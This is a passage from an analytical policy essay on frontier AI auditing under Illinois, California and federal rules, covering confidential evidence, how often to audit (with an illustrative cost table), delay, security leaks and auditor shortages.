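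But a regulator doesn't always see more than the public. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, the developer sends the state the same redacted audit report that it publishes. The state can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. The bill exempts any unredacted copies that agencies hold from freedom of information requests, but it doesn't give agencies a clear right to those copies. The auditor may therefore know a good deal that neither the public nor the state does.

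The replacement theorem can still apply when evidence is confidential. If the regulator makes the release decision, the regulator must see every result and know how each test works, but no one else needs to see the results. A single final audit can also reproduce a mixture of public and confidential results if the auditor gives the regulator the full report and the public a summary.

Confidentiality matters more when customers make the decision. Suppose a model publicly passes the ordinary audit from the first section, so everyone thinks it is safe with probability 0.87. The state also receives a confidential assessment that flags 70% of dangerous models and no safe ones. This assessment will flag about 9% of the models that passed in public. The state then knows that a flagged model is dangerous, while customers still think it is probably safe.

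If the state can block release, the confidential assessment doubles the expected payoff, from 0.22 to 0.44. Customers also gain, because they can infer from a release that the state found nothing, which raises the probability of safety to 0.96. If the state can only file the report, the payoff stays at 0.22. California and Illinois are closer to the second case, since neither law lets officials block a release. Officials who learned of a danger could still warn the developer or other authorities.

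If the government announced that a model had met a classified threshold on a secret test, outsiders couldn't work out from this how likely the model was to be safe, because they wouldn't know the test's error rates. Secrecy does make it harder for a developer to train its model for the test. An agency could keep that advantage and still let outsiders interpret the result by keeping the questions secret and publishing the test's error rates, if it knew them.

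### The case for continuing audits, and the costs

Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* makes the fullest case for continuous auditing. It proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification meant to withstand deception by the company. It also proposes matching the frequency of each kind of check to how fast what it examines changes.

A simple calculation shows how this might work for a model in internal use. Suppose a safe model has a 4% chance each month of becoming dangerous. A dangerous one does harm of 0.5 a month until the next audit, which always finds the problem, and the developer then fixes it at once. Each audit costs 0.1. If audits are $T$ months apart, the average cost per month is roughly

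$$\frac{0.1}{T}+\frac{0.04\times 0.5\times T}{2},$$

which is lowest when $T$ is about 3.2 months. The table gives more exact figures:

| Time between audits | Audit costs per month | Expected harm per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 3 months | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.062 |
| 6 months | 0.017 | 0.055 | 0.072 |
| 12 months | 0.008 | 0.103 | 0.111 |

In this example, monthly audits are about as bad as annual ones, because they cost as much as the harm they prevent. The best interval depends on the square root of the costs and rates, so it halves if models change four times as fast. If a check costs a hundredth as much, the interval falls from 3.2 months to about ten days. This supports Brundage and colleagues' proposal to combine infrequent deep reviews with constant automated monitoring. However, the harm and cost figures are invented, and nobody has good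 estimates of them for real models.

Developers' most common complaint about testing is delay. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft of Trump's order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued the longer timeline would slow product releases.

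In the running example, the loss from delay is fairly small. Suppose the ordinary audit takes one month, and each released model loses 0.05 in value for every month of delay. The audit is then worth 0.19 to the regulator. A three-month audit that passed as many safe models would be better if it let through fewer than about 16% of dangerous models, compared with 20% for the one-month audit. A modest improvement in the test would therefore justify two more months. A developer would see this differently, because it bears the loss from delay but may bear little of the harm.

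Security is a harder problem, because an in-depth audit of a company creates new ways for secrets to leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details held in federal systems could attract attackers, and that companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. If each audit carried a 1% chance of a serious leak, monthly audits would carry about an 11% chance over a year. Auditors who worked permanently inside a company might reduce how often sensitive information is transferred, but they would also have access to it for longer.

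The Illinois bill lets developers limit this risk by making auditors work on the premises and restricting what they copy or write down. This can weaken the audit, since an auditor who can't keep notes will find it harder to compare evidence from different months. The Federation of American Scientists would use research centres that already have secure facilities and technical staff. It accepts that another assessor adds time and expense, but thinks both are manageable.

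There may also be too few qualified auditors. Illinois audits begin a year before California's registry must be fully working, and under the White House accord six large companies are looking for auditors at once. Illinois's independence rule sensibly excludes anyone with a financial interest in the developer, but this shrinks the pool further.

The replacement theorem is more relevant when auditors are scarce. Suppose the available auditors can carry out 24 thorough audits a year, and six companies each release four models in that time. Every model can have one thorough audit. If the regulator demands three audits per model, each audit will get a third of the effort. Splitting the effort adds no information for the release decision, and auditors will spend some of their time starting again at each audit. An early audit is then worthwhile only if it prevents harm or changes the developer's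 behaviour.

### The conditions one by one

Most of the eight conditions behind the replacement result, listed in the second section, do not hold for AI audits. But some of these failures are reasons for better or longer testing just before release rather than for earlier audits.

| Condition | Does it hold for AI audits? | What this means for a single final audit |
|---|---|---|
| The final auditor can run any test it needs | No, because time, access and known methods limit it | It may need several different tests, but can run them all late |
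| Regulators update by Bayes' rule from a shared prior | Unknown | Splitting the evidence could help or harm |
| One party designs all the tests | No | The order of tests and the last word matter |
| Nobody decides anything before the last result | No, since companies use models internally before release | It comes too late for those decisions |
| Tests are free and take no time | No | It can delay release, and too many audits waste effort |
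| The model doesn't change | No, until the developer fixes the release version | It examines the right version for release, but not earlier ones |
| Audits don't affect behaviour | Probably not | It may give weaker reasons for early safety work |
| Everyone sees all results and knows the test designs | No, though regulators see some confidential results | It works if the decision maker sees everything |

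The result applies best in the last weeks before release, once the developer has stopped changing the model. Suppose a government agency has 30 days with the finished version, designs its own tests and sees every result. It gains nothing by presenting its findings in three reports instead of one, even if it runs the tests in stages. The federal scheme could fit this case if developers gave agencies the final version. However, the order doesn't require them to, and the agencies can't formally block a release.

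This condition fails most clearly for internal use. SB 53 and the Illinois bill both require large developers to describe how they review risks before they use a model extensively inside the company, so lawmakers already treat internal use as a separate decision from release. But the outside audit in Illinois happens once a year, regardless of what the company decides in between, and the quarterly summaries come from the company itself. Neither guarantees that an independent auditor has examined a model before employees start to rely on it.

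Lawmakers also make decisions that can't wait for every model's final audit. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is partly meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later laws. A result from the middle of a model's development may therefore be useful to lawmakers even if it doesn't affect that model's release. However, one well-timed report could serve this purpose as well as several.

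The condition about behaviour is the hardest to judge. Illinois and the EU put legal pressure on developers to follow their own frameworks, which could encourage safety work long before release. The nursing home study found that inspections change behaviour, but no comparable study covers AI developers, and the first mandatory Illinois audits are more than a year away. Fines under the American laws are low, so any effect is likely to come from publicity, customers who ask for a clean report, or fear of stricter rules.
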